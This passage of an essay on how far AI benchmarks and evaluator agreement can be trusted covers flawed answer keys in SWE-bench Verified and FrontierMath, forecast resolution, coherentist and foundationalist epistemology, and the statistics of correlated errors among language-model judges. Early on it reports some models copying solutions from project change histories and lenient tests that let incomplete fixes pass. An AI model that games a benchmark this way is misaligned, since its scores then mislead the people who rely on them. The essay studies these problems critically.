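The engineers judged each task before they saw the automated analysis, so the similarity between the two results is more informative than if they had only approved the agents' verdicts. But it is not evidence about the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If some of those are broken too, the estimate is too low.

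The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that allow incomplete fixes to pass. Engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and agents for 4.1%. Such tests make AI systems look better than they are, so it is useful that engineers, and not only agents, looked for them.

The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these may have had tests that were too easy to pass, and on others models may have guessed an unstated requirement or been exposed to the solution beforehand. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent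 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

At least one outside audit has checked the whole set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how it found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the request was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes solvable tasks whose tests were too lenient, so the two results are compatible. The outside audit did not depend on OpenAI's filter.

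### Answers written by experts

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which take a specialist several hours or more. Mathematicians write each problem and its answer, and other experts vet them. A system submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, also relies on final answers that a machine can check. As *Formal Conjectures* points out, checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unexamined, so a system can earn the point with a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer.

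In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

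This audit covered every part of the benchmark, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered a selection of problems that a model had failed. The 42% is therefore a better guide to how often experts make mistakes on questions like these, and it is surprisingly high for problems that specialists had written and vetted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and a small slip can make the whole item wrong when a problem has a single exact answer. If all 147 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%.

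All the models scored higher after the corrections, but their ranking stayed similar. So the old key seriously understated what the models could do, although it still ranked them fairly well. The AI system used in the review may have missed some errors, because it would not flag an error if it made the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. The human reviewers who followed could reject false alarms, but they would be less likely to find errors the AI had not flagged.

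Outsiders can check few of FrontierMath's answers because Epoch keeps all but twelve of the problems private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes an exchange in which an outsider pointed out that a formula in the first public example made no sense, and the problem's author agreed. Keeping the problems private helps prevent models from learning the answers, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents most mathematicians from noticing when an answer is wrong.

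Experts can instead read a system's whole proof, as a group of mathematicians did over two days at Harvard. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs fell close to that line, which made the final scores slightly uncertain. Graders who read the whole argument catch bad reasoning that they would miss by comparing final answers, but they have to decide how much repair a proof can need and still count as correct.

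### Events in the world

Forecasts seem to avoid these problems, except that they still need a resolution rule, which defines what has to happen for a forecast to count as right. A system that predicts in January what will happen in June cannot have learned the answer in training, and nobody has to write an answer key, because events determine the answer.

*Formal Conjectures* includes a set of 100 statements that were believed to be open problems when they were selected. Suppose an AI forecaster had given an 80% probability that at least 15 of them would be solved by a certain date. Seventeen have since been reclassified as solved, so the forecast appears to be right. However, three of the 17 turned out to have been solved before the selection. If those don't count, the total is 14 and the forecast is wrong. Of the 14, one was solved only as a consequence of a related result, and 13 have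 a formal proof of their own.

The difference greatly affects the forecaster's score. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. With a stated probability of 0.8, the forecaster gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Two judges could agree on what happened to all 100 problems and still give these different scores because they disagree about what the question meant.

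A more careful question would have excluded problems that someone had already solved. But its author would have had to realise that the list might contain some, and even the maintainers didn't know that it did. The maintainers also inspect any proof of an open conjecture by hand, in case it settles a version that was formalised incorrectly.

Similar questions arise with real forecasts. In 2025, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year at under 20%. OpenAI then said that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, in a test it ran itself under the competition's time limits. Three former medallists graded the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that the markets used slightly stricter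 criteria, so a model could write proofs worth a gold medal without meeting them. People had to decide beforehand what would count as winning gold, and afterwards whether OpenAI's test met that definition.

Another example is whether an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has passed Lean's check, but two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, it is debatable whether the AI system solved the problem, and no proof checker can settle that.

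### How much interpretation each standard needs

Formal proof needs the least interpretation. People have to judge whether a formal statement means what they intended, but they can do this before any system attempts to prove it, and the rest is mechanical. This gives a strong foundationalist only near-certainty that a particular string of symbols follows from the axioms. Whether that string expresses the twin prime conjecture remains open to correction. Forecasts of a published number, such as a share's closing price on a named day, need slightly more interpretation, as long as everyone agrees on the publisher.

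Experts' answers to mathematical problems come next. Such a problem has one right answer, so once the wording is clear, nobody has to decide which other answers are acceptable. The key can still be inaccurate, as FrontierMath's 42% shows, because an expert can understand a problem perfectly and still make a mistake in solving it. Questions outside mathematics are often harder to word precisely, and judging a whole proof takes more interpretation than comparing two numbers.

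Software tests require even more interpretation, because the request is in ordinary language and many different programs can satisfy it. The person who writes the tests has to distinguish those programs from ones that only seem to work. A test can therefore run exactly as intended and still reject a good solution because a function's name differs from the one used in the test.

Forecasts about achievements, such as solving a problem or winning a medal, need the most judgment to score. The event itself is independent of the forecaster, but people have to decide whether it counts. They must apply a rule to circumstances its writer may not have foreseen, and they often already know who will benefit from the decision.

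## The argument that standards and evaluations support each other

Auditors found many of the errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench by comparing the answer keys with other evidence, some of it from AI systems. Coherentists see nothing unusual in this. They think an answer key gives people reasons to revise their opinion of a system, the system's results can give them reasons to revise the key, and people don't have to settle either one first.

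### What coherentists claim

Coherentists hold that a system of beliefs is justified to the extent that it is coherent, and that any belief in it can be revised. Moderate foundationalists agree that any belief can be revised, but disagree with coherentists about where a belief's justification comes from.

Coherence requires more than consistency. "The melon is ripe" and "the bus is late" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Laurence BonJour's 1985 criteria for coherence. A coherent system contains no contradictions and few beliefs that the rest of it makes improbable. Its beliefs support each other through many strong inferences, it does not split into unconnected parts, and it contains few unexplained anomalies. BonJour largely left open how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

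A belief can also belong to a coherent system without gaining much support from it. Suppose the record of barley in field 12 agrees with the seed receipts and the farmer's account, but nobody knows who recorded field 40 and no other evidence bears on it. The entry on field 40 gains little support from the rest of the answer key, however well the rest fits together.

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Neurath thought observation reports could be revised too. On this view, a benchmark's makers can use seed receipts to correct the surveyors' records one year, and use new field visits to correct the receipts the next. If they distrusted all their evidence at once, they would have nothing left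 to make corrections with.

### Quine and one failed test item

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that statements about the world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". A prediction follows from several beliefs together. If it fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure does not show which.

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "A flight leaves London at 09:40 and lands in Paris at 12:00. How long is the flight?" Paris is an hour ahead of London, so the flight takes 1 hour 20 minutes if both times are local and 2 hours 20 minutes if both are London time. A developer expects her model to get this right, but the results file lists its answer as incorrect. Her prediction relied on the model, the answer key, the question's wording and the grading program, and a fault in any of them could explain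 the result.

| Possible fault | What might have happened | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It ignored the time difference and answered 2 hours 20 minutes. | It makes the same mistake with other cities, even when the question specifies local times. |
| The answer key | Its author ignored the time difference and recorded 2 hours 20 minutes, while the model answered 1 hour 20 minutes. | The airline's records show that the flight takes 1 hour 20 minutes. |
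| The wording | The author meant one kind of time and the model assumed the other. | Careful readers split between the two answers, but agree once the author adds "local times". |
| The grading program | The model answered "80 minutes" and the program accepted only "1 hour 20 minutes". | The program rejects other correct ways of writing the recorded answer. |

More than one of these may be true, and each test relies on further beliefs, such as the belief that the airline's records are up to date. Quine held that people can keep believing any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. The developer could keep insisting that the flight takes 2 hours 20 minutes if she were willing to say that the airline's records, the pilot's log and the passengers' watches were all wrong. Quine thought that even the laws of logic were open to revision, and mentioned a proposal to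 give one up to simplify quantum mechanics.

Quine thought some revisions were more sensible than others. For example, an experience might lead people to give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and a few related beliefs, without changing their physics. He explained such choices by a preference for simplicity and for changing their system of beliefs as little as possible.

These preferences are not enough to show whether the key or the model is wrong when an item fails. If a company has already announced its model's score, quietly changing one entry in the key may disturb its beliefs very little. The airline's records are a better reason to change the entry because they would probably have been different if the flight had taken longer. Quine's argument shows that a failed item alone cannot prove either the key or the model wrong, but it does not make the choice between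 them arbitrary, because the developer can look for evidence that does not depend on whichever part she suspects.

### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

A moderate foundationalist could agree with all of this. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, attacked basic beliefs directly. If a belief is basic, he argued, it must have some feature that makes it likely to be true. There is then an argument in its favour:

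1. This belief has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are very likely to be true.
3. Therefore this belief is very likely to be true.

In the surveyor's case, F might be that a trained person formed the belief while looking at the crop in daylight. BonJour required the believer to be justified in accepting both premises. At least one of them has to rest on experience, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone that there is barley in a particular field. The belief therefore depends on another belief about the world, so it is not basic.

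One reply is that the premises have to be true, but nobody has to believe them. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong compared basic knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer, which is reliable even though the thermometer has no reasons. BonJour objected that the belief would then be true only by accident, as far as the believer can tell. He compared the reply to ending a regress of causes by stipulating that some events don't need a cause.

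But BonJour's own requirement may be too strict. The two premises are beliefs as well, so each needs a supporting argument, whose premises need arguments too. Critics have concluded that if the requirement were right, nobody would be justified in believing anything, including BonJour's premises. A coherentist who keeps the requirement also has to explain how people could be justified in believing that their whole system of beliefs is coherent, when nobody can survey all their beliefs. BonJour admitted that arguing by elimination is risky and that the regress might support only scepticism.

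For answer keys, the requirement is as reasonable as Sellars's demand that someone know the observers are reliable. No entry in a published key is basic for the people who use it, even if the surveyor's belief was basic for him.

### Two laboratories that contradict each other

Suppose two laboratories, one in Lyon and one in Leeds, test whether an AI system can tell from a photograph if a melon is ripe. Both use photographs of the same 1,000 melons, and both define a ripe melon as one with at least 10% sugar. Each has its own answer key, a judge model that marks outputs, and a trained system. Within each laboratory, all three agree about every melon. But Lyon and Leeds give opposite answers for every melon.

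This could easily happen. Someone at one of the laboratories might have swapped the two labels when compiling the key. The laboratory then trained its judge on the key and its system on the judge's verdicts, so the mistake spread to both.

Every melon is either ripe or unripe by the shared definition, so exactly one laboratory is right about each. If Lyon is right about a proportion *p* of the melons, Leeds is right about 1 − *p*, and their average accuracy is 50%. Someone who relied on perfect internal agreement to choose a laboratory could only pick at random, and would be no more accurate, on average, than someone who tossed a coin for each melon.

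Sextus's objection to circular justification seems to apply to both laboratories. The staff at Lyon trust the key because the judge agrees with it, trust the judge because the system's outputs agree with its verdicts, and trust the system because it scores well on the key. Coherentists usually answer that justification belongs to the whole set of beliefs. That answer may clear Lyon of circular reasoning, but Leeds can give it too. BonJour himself held that a standard of justification needs a further argument that it is likely to lead to true beliefs. Agreement among the key, the judge and the system would not meet that requirement.

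A better reply for coherentists is that the staff's beliefs should include what they know about how they built the judge and the system. Anyone who knows that Lyon trained the judge on the key would expect the two to agree whether or not the key was right, so their agreement adds little to the case for the key. A coherentist can therefore criticise both laboratories for counting the same evidence three times.

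This still gives no reason to prefer one laboratory to the other. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it, which philosophers call the alternative-systems objection. The natural response is to bring in more evidence. Lyon and Leeds might compare their labels with the dates the farm picked the melons, or with complaints from greengrocers about hard fruit. This evidence would probably fit one key much better than the other, which in practice might well expose the swapped labels.

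But an opponent can enlarge the rival system too, by adding different picking dates and invented complaints from greengrocers. The obvious answer is that the real complaints came from people who had tasted the melons. That answer, though, depends on where the beliefs came from as well as on how they fit together.

Even if Leeds closed and Lyon had no rival, Lyon would still have a problem, because its comparisons between its key, judge and system would come out the same if every melon in the warehouse were unripe. This is the isolation objection, that coherence among beliefs gives no reason to think they match the world. Neurath's sailors don't have this difficulty, because they discover a rotten plank when water comes in from outside the ship.

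### BonJour's observation requirement

To get evidence from the melons themselves, a researcher at Leeds could cut one open and put a drop of juice on a refractometer, which estimates sugar content from how much the juice bends light. She looks at the scale and finds herself believing, without inferring it from anything else, that it reads 13%. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes his example of seeing a red book on a desk and his explanation that such beliefs have causes outside the system of beliefs but are justified only from within it. The researcher's belief about the scale is justified because she also believes that her beliefs about scales, in good light, have usually been true.

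BonJour then added an Observation Requirement, under which a justified system of beliefs about the world must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself. Suppose the researcher at Leeds measures 50 melons that her laboratory's key lists as unripe, and all of them have more than 10% sugar. The system now contains 50 beliefs that count as reliable within it but contradict the key. Her colleagues could blame the refractometer and try another, but if they kept rejecting every observation, their system would no longer meet the requirement.

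Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, pointed out that the requirement can be understood in two ways. The first only requires the system to include the belief that some of its beliefs come from experience. Leeds could then comply with a file of 50 invented readings that everyone there believed to be genuine. The second requires that some beliefs really do come from experience. This excludes the invented file, but it makes justification depend on something besides relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

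BonJour later accepted this criticism. He had argued that a system of beliefs is justified only if people actually hold and apply it, and that an invented system would soon lose its coherence because the observations it predicted would not occur. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) conceded that this argument works only if people can be directly aware of which beliefs they have and when those beliefs occur. Coherentists cannot assume such awareness, because under their theory they can appeal only to further beliefs about their beliefs. He gave up pure coherentism, though he still expected the correct view to have a large coherentist part, and went on to defend a traditional form of foundationalism.

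Other coherence theorists also give special weight to beliefs close to experience. Paul Thagard holds that reports of observations are acceptable to some degree on their own, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his theory as a weak foundationalism. The objections seem to rule out justification by coherence alone, but they do not show that experience alone justifies any belief, because support from other beliefs might always be needed too.

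### Haack's crossword

Susan Haack developed that possibility in her 1993 book *Evidence and Inquiry* and called it foundherentism. She compares justification to solving a crossword. The clues correspond to experience, and the completed entries to a person's other beliefs. The University of Southampton's *Justification* points out that a solver cannot simply write in any words that fit the grid.

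Suppose a crossword has a six-letter word running across and a five-letter word running down from its third square. BARLEY and RIGHT would fit, and so would MILLET and LIGHT. Without clues, the solver has no reason to prefer either pair, just as there was no reason to prefer Lyon or Leeds. The clue for the word across is "Cereal crop", which suits both BARLEY and MILLET. The clue for the word down is "Opposite of left", so that word is RIGHT. Its R is the third letter of the word across, which must therefore be BARLEY. The solver needed the clue to know that the answer was a cereal and the crossing entry to know which one.

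On Haack's account, how justified a belief is depends on three things:

- how strongly the person's evidence supports it
- how secure their other reasons are, apart from the belief in question
- how much of the relevant evidence they have

Haack's condition about other reasons deals with circularity. If the solver couldn't read the down clue and chose RIGHT only because BARLEY supplied an R, then RIGHT adds no support for BARLEY. In the same way, Lyon's judge adds no support for Lyon's key. The condition is very close to independence of justification, and it applies to every entry in turn, so no entry has to be permanently exempt from checking.

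Experience also has to be of the right kind to support a belief. Haack considers someone who believes there is a female day-old chick in front of him. Normal observers cannot tell the sex of a chick at that age, so seeing it clearly gives his belief less support than he might suppose. A label for a melon's sugar content likewise has less support if the labeler saw only a photograph and people cannot judge sugar content from photographs.

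The crossword comparison is incomplete because clues are already in words, while experience may not be. BonJour objected that Haack stipulates how to describe an experience as evidence without explaining how the experience supports one description rather than another. Haack replied that her descriptions follow how people ordinarily talk about what they see, including the distance and lighting. This reply makes her account fit everyday judgements of evidence, but it does not explain why those judgements are right.

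### Whether Haack's view differs from moderate foundationalism

Haack says it does, because foundationalists let support run only from basic beliefs to the rest. But some versions of foundationalism are less strict. BonJour described one in which experience gives basic beliefs a little justification, and coherence with other beliefs then raises that justification to the level needed for knowledge. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, requires only that other justified beliefs get part of their justification from basic ones.

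Haack called the version BonJour described "feeble foundationalism" and argued that it makes no sense. It treats a person's other beliefs as irrelevant to the initial justification for thinking there is a dog in the room, but as relevant when that justification needs strengthening. She argued that nobody could hold that belief without other beliefs about dogs and about where they were, and saw no good reason to ignore those beliefs at the start.

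A foundationalist can reply that needing other beliefs to understand a thought is different from needing them as evidence for it. The researcher at Leeds has to know what numerals are before she can believe that the scale reads 13%, but her evidence that it reads 13% rather than 8% comes from looking at the scale, not from her knowledge of numerals. Haack could answer that looking at the scale gives evidence only to someone who also has reason to trust her eyes, which returns the argument to the dispute over whether people need reasons to trust observation.

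BonJour also raised a difficulty for Haack. If coherence alone cannot justify beliefs, any support that derived beliefs give must come from elsewhere, most obviously from the basic beliefs. Probability results support this point, since on standard assumptions agreement between independent reports adds nothing if each report has no credibility on its own. But the results do not show that this initial credibility has to come from experience alone, and Haack denies that it does. BonJour doubted that the question of which view was right was even clearly defined.

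Philosophers still disagree about whether experience can justify a belief without help from other beliefs, but this disagreement would not change what the laboratories should do. Haack and a moderate foundationalist would both tell them to measure some melons, check the refractometer if its readings conflicted with everything else they knew, and use the picking dates as further evidence. A strong foundationalist would want readings that no later evidence could overturn, which a refractometer cannot provide. A coherentist who accepted only the weaker reading of the Observation Requirement would have no grounds to object to a file of invented readings if everyone at the laboratory believed them.

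## What agreement between evaluators shows without an answer key

Two evaluators without an answer key can still compare their answers. How far their agreement supports an answer depends on how accurate they are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Probability theory makes this relationship exact and settles part of the dispute between coherentists and foundationalists.

### Two evaluators who give the same answer

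Suppose two evaluators answer the same multiple-choice questions. Each question has *n* options, all equally likely to be right. Each evaluator picks the right option with probability *p* and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the others. Given the right answer, their choices are independent.

Both evaluators are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they pick the same wrong option with probability 1/(n − 1). So the chance that an agreed answer is right is:

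p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/(n − 1))

With five options and evaluators who are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90, so an answer that both give is right 90% of the time. If each is right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the formula gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.20, so agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If each is right 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing, an answer that both give is right only about 5% of the time.

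Now suppose the evaluators are right 60% of the time, but the second copies the first on half the questions. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22. An agreed answer is right with probability 0.48/0.70, or about 0.69. Copying also raises the agreement rate from 40% to 70%, so anyone who judged the evaluators by how often they agreed would think they had improved.

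### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 C. I. Lewis made a similar argument about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories (a large *n* in the formula), so two are unlikely to tell the same one. With 1,000 possible stories and witnesses who are right only 10% of the time, a story that two of them tell is right 92.5% of the time.

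Lewis thought that each witness needed some initial credibility. BonJour, then a coherentist, replied that Lewis's own example showed the opposite, and that enough agreement between independent witnesses would make truth-telling the only available explanation. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism explains that Lewis was right if "independent" has its usual meaning in probability theory. Michael Huemer argued for this in 1997, and Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

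If a witness's report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. If two such witnesses are independent, their pair of reports is also equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the probability either.

Lewis himself used a weaker notion of independence, under which agreement can support a claim that neither report supports alone. As a contrived example, suppose a developer has trained two models in the same way. There is a 20% chance that the training worked, in which case both models are always right. Otherwise both are always wrong, and each picks at random among the four wrong options. One model's answer is right 20% of the time, the same as a guess among the five options. But if both give the same answer, it is right half the time, because they are as likely to agree on the right answer (0.2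 × 1 = 0.2) as on a wrong one (0.8 × ¼ = 0.2).

The models do not influence each other, but they are not independent in the usual sense, because if one is right the other must be too. BonJour could say that their agreement is evidence of good training. But that argument depends on our already knowing how well-trained and badly trained models behave, which we did not learn from their agreement.

### Whether more coherent reports are more likely to be true

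A more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent, equally reliable and have some credibility. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in 2003, and Olsson proved another in 2005.

Suppose one of ten guests at a party took the last slice of cake, and three of the guests are children. In one version, two witnesses separately say that Anna took it. In the other, they are asked only whether it was a child or an adult, and both say a child. Each witness either saw the theft or guesses at random among the ten guests. The agreement about Anna is more striking. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that both claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. This gives 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10 for the agreement about Anna and 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3, for the agreement about a child.

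| Chance that each witness saw the theft | Chance that "Anna" is right if both say it | Chance that "a child" is right if both say it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 45% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

When two sets of reports are compared, the more coherent set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, but less likely if they are poor. A measure that ranked the two sets the other way round would be wrong for good witnesses instead. Olsson's proof uses this kind of reversal to show that any measure that distinguishes such cases will sometimes rank them wrongly. Bovens and Hartmann used two sets of three claims, where the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

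Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the results as paradoxical because people rely on coherence all the time in everyday life and science. One response comes from Staffan Angere's computer simulations, in which more coherent sets were usually also more probable, for almost every established measure of coherence. Coherence may therefore be a useful but fallible sign of truth. But converting an agreement rate into a probability also requires knowing how reliable the evaluators are.

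### Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

With three evaluators, much of that information can come from the agreement rates. Suppose the evaluators mark outputs as "pass" or "fail", make errors independently, and are each as accurate on outputs that should pass as on those that should fail. For an evaluator with accuracy *p*, let *d* = 2*p* − 1. Then *d* is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one who tosses a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

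Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Replacing each p with (1 + d)/2 simplifies this to (1 + d₁d₂)/2. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives d₁d₂.

Say the first and second evaluators agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then:

- d₁d₂ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
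- d₁d₃ = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- d₂d₃ = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64, so d₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If d₁ is 0.8, then d₂ is 0.6 and d₃ is 0.4, and the evaluators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If d₁ is −0.8, they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The agreement rates cannot show which solution is correct, because swapping "pass" and "fail" in the true answers does not change how often the evaluators agree. Lyon and Leeds, with their opposite labels for every melon, were in the same position. Adding more outputs or evaluators would not help. Choosing between the solutions requires an assumption, such as that the first evaluator is right more than half the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a more general model with yes-or-no labels.

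Very little outside evidence may be enough to justify the assumption. Suppose the first evaluator marks three items whose correct verdicts people already know, and gets all three right. The chance of this is 0.9³, or about 73%, if its accuracy is 90%, and 0.1³, or 0.1%, if its accuracy is 10%. Three items are enough here because the agreement rates have already ruled out every other accuracy. They would not be enough to distinguish 90% from 80%.

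### Dawid and Skene's method

Real evaluators are often better at recognising one kind of output than another. A lenient grader, for example, passes nearly everything that deserves to pass, along with much that does not. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that allows for this. They were concerned with errors in patients' records, where the true response may be unavailable. Their method, which researchers now apply to language models, alternates between two steps:

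1. Use the current estimates of each evaluator's error rates, and of how common each answer is, to calculate the probability of every possible true answer for each item.
2. Use those probabilities in place of a key to estimate the error rates and the frequency of each answer again.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. As an example of the first step, suppose the evaluator who is right 90% of the time says "pass", while the two who are right 80% and 70% of the time say "fail". If the output deserves to pass, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it deserves to fail, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. When passes and fails are equally common, the output has a 49% chance of deserving to pass, although a majority voted against it.

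This looks very much like coherentism, since the answers and the opinions of the evaluators change together. But the procedure has mirror-image solutions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to verdicts from language models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. That choice depends on the assumption that the majority is usually right.

### Hui and Walter's method

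When only two medical tests are available to compare, treating the older one as correct makes the new one look worse than it is. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of both tests without assuming that either is correct. Researchers give both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. The method assumes that the tests make errors independently and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

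The six unknowns are a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the share of people in each population who have the disease. Each population supplies three independent figures, because the results fall into four groups (both tests positive, both negative, only the first positive, or only the second positive) whose proportions add up to 1. Two populations therefore supply the six figures needed. This case also has a mirror-image solution, which Hui and Walter excluded by assuming that the standard test has some practical value.

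The method was applied to two tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. It estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the standard test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture had found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

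The comparison is encouraging, but everyone in the culture study had the disease, so it could check only the estimates of how often the tests miss the disease, not how often they wrongly detect it. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example look for a reaction in the skin of the arm. If some healthy people react to both, the method will tend to count them as ill.

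An AI developer could use the method by having two language models judge the outputs of a weak system and a strong one. But the judges may have different error rates for the two systems, perhaps because a strong system's mistakes are harder to notice. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads of an agent's actions, so people generally can't assume that the rates for one agent hold for another.

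### How often language models make the same mistakes

Both methods usually rely on independent errors, but language models share many of theirs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

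Pairs of models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If two evaluators are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions, the agreement formula gives an 87% chance that an answer they agree on is right. This assumes that when both are wrong, they choose the same answer one third of the time. If they do so 60% of the time instead, the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to 79%, and this still assumes that they don't tend to get the same questions wrong.

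Some of these errors may come from the answer key rather than the models. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as having made the same mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. It lists faulty questions, shared misconceptions and similar training data as possible explanations.

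More recent studies measured how shared errors affect panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items in the main test was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 items, all nine models disagreed with the reference answer. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

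Kohli summarised the overlap as an effective number of judges, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. With *r* at 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, although independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

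People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may reflect a different idea of what counts as a contradiction. In about half of the cases where every judge was wrong, the judges answered "contradiction" too readily. But Kohli also found an effective panel size of 2.0 on RewardBench, a different task in which judges choose the better of two responses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, a verdict that two judges agree on is wrong about 5% of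 the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent.

Wrong reference labels might explain part of this correlation. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the average correlation among ten weaker judges barely changed. But those judges disagreed with the labels on more than a third of the pairs, and a few wrong labels would affect the correlation much more for judges that disagreed on only 8%.

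A majority vote among models that share errors can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

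### Judges that favour similar models

Errors that a system shares with its judge raise its score, just as errors shared with an answer key do. Kim and colleagues found that when they used a judge model's answers as the key, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers earned no credit on questions the judge had got wrong.

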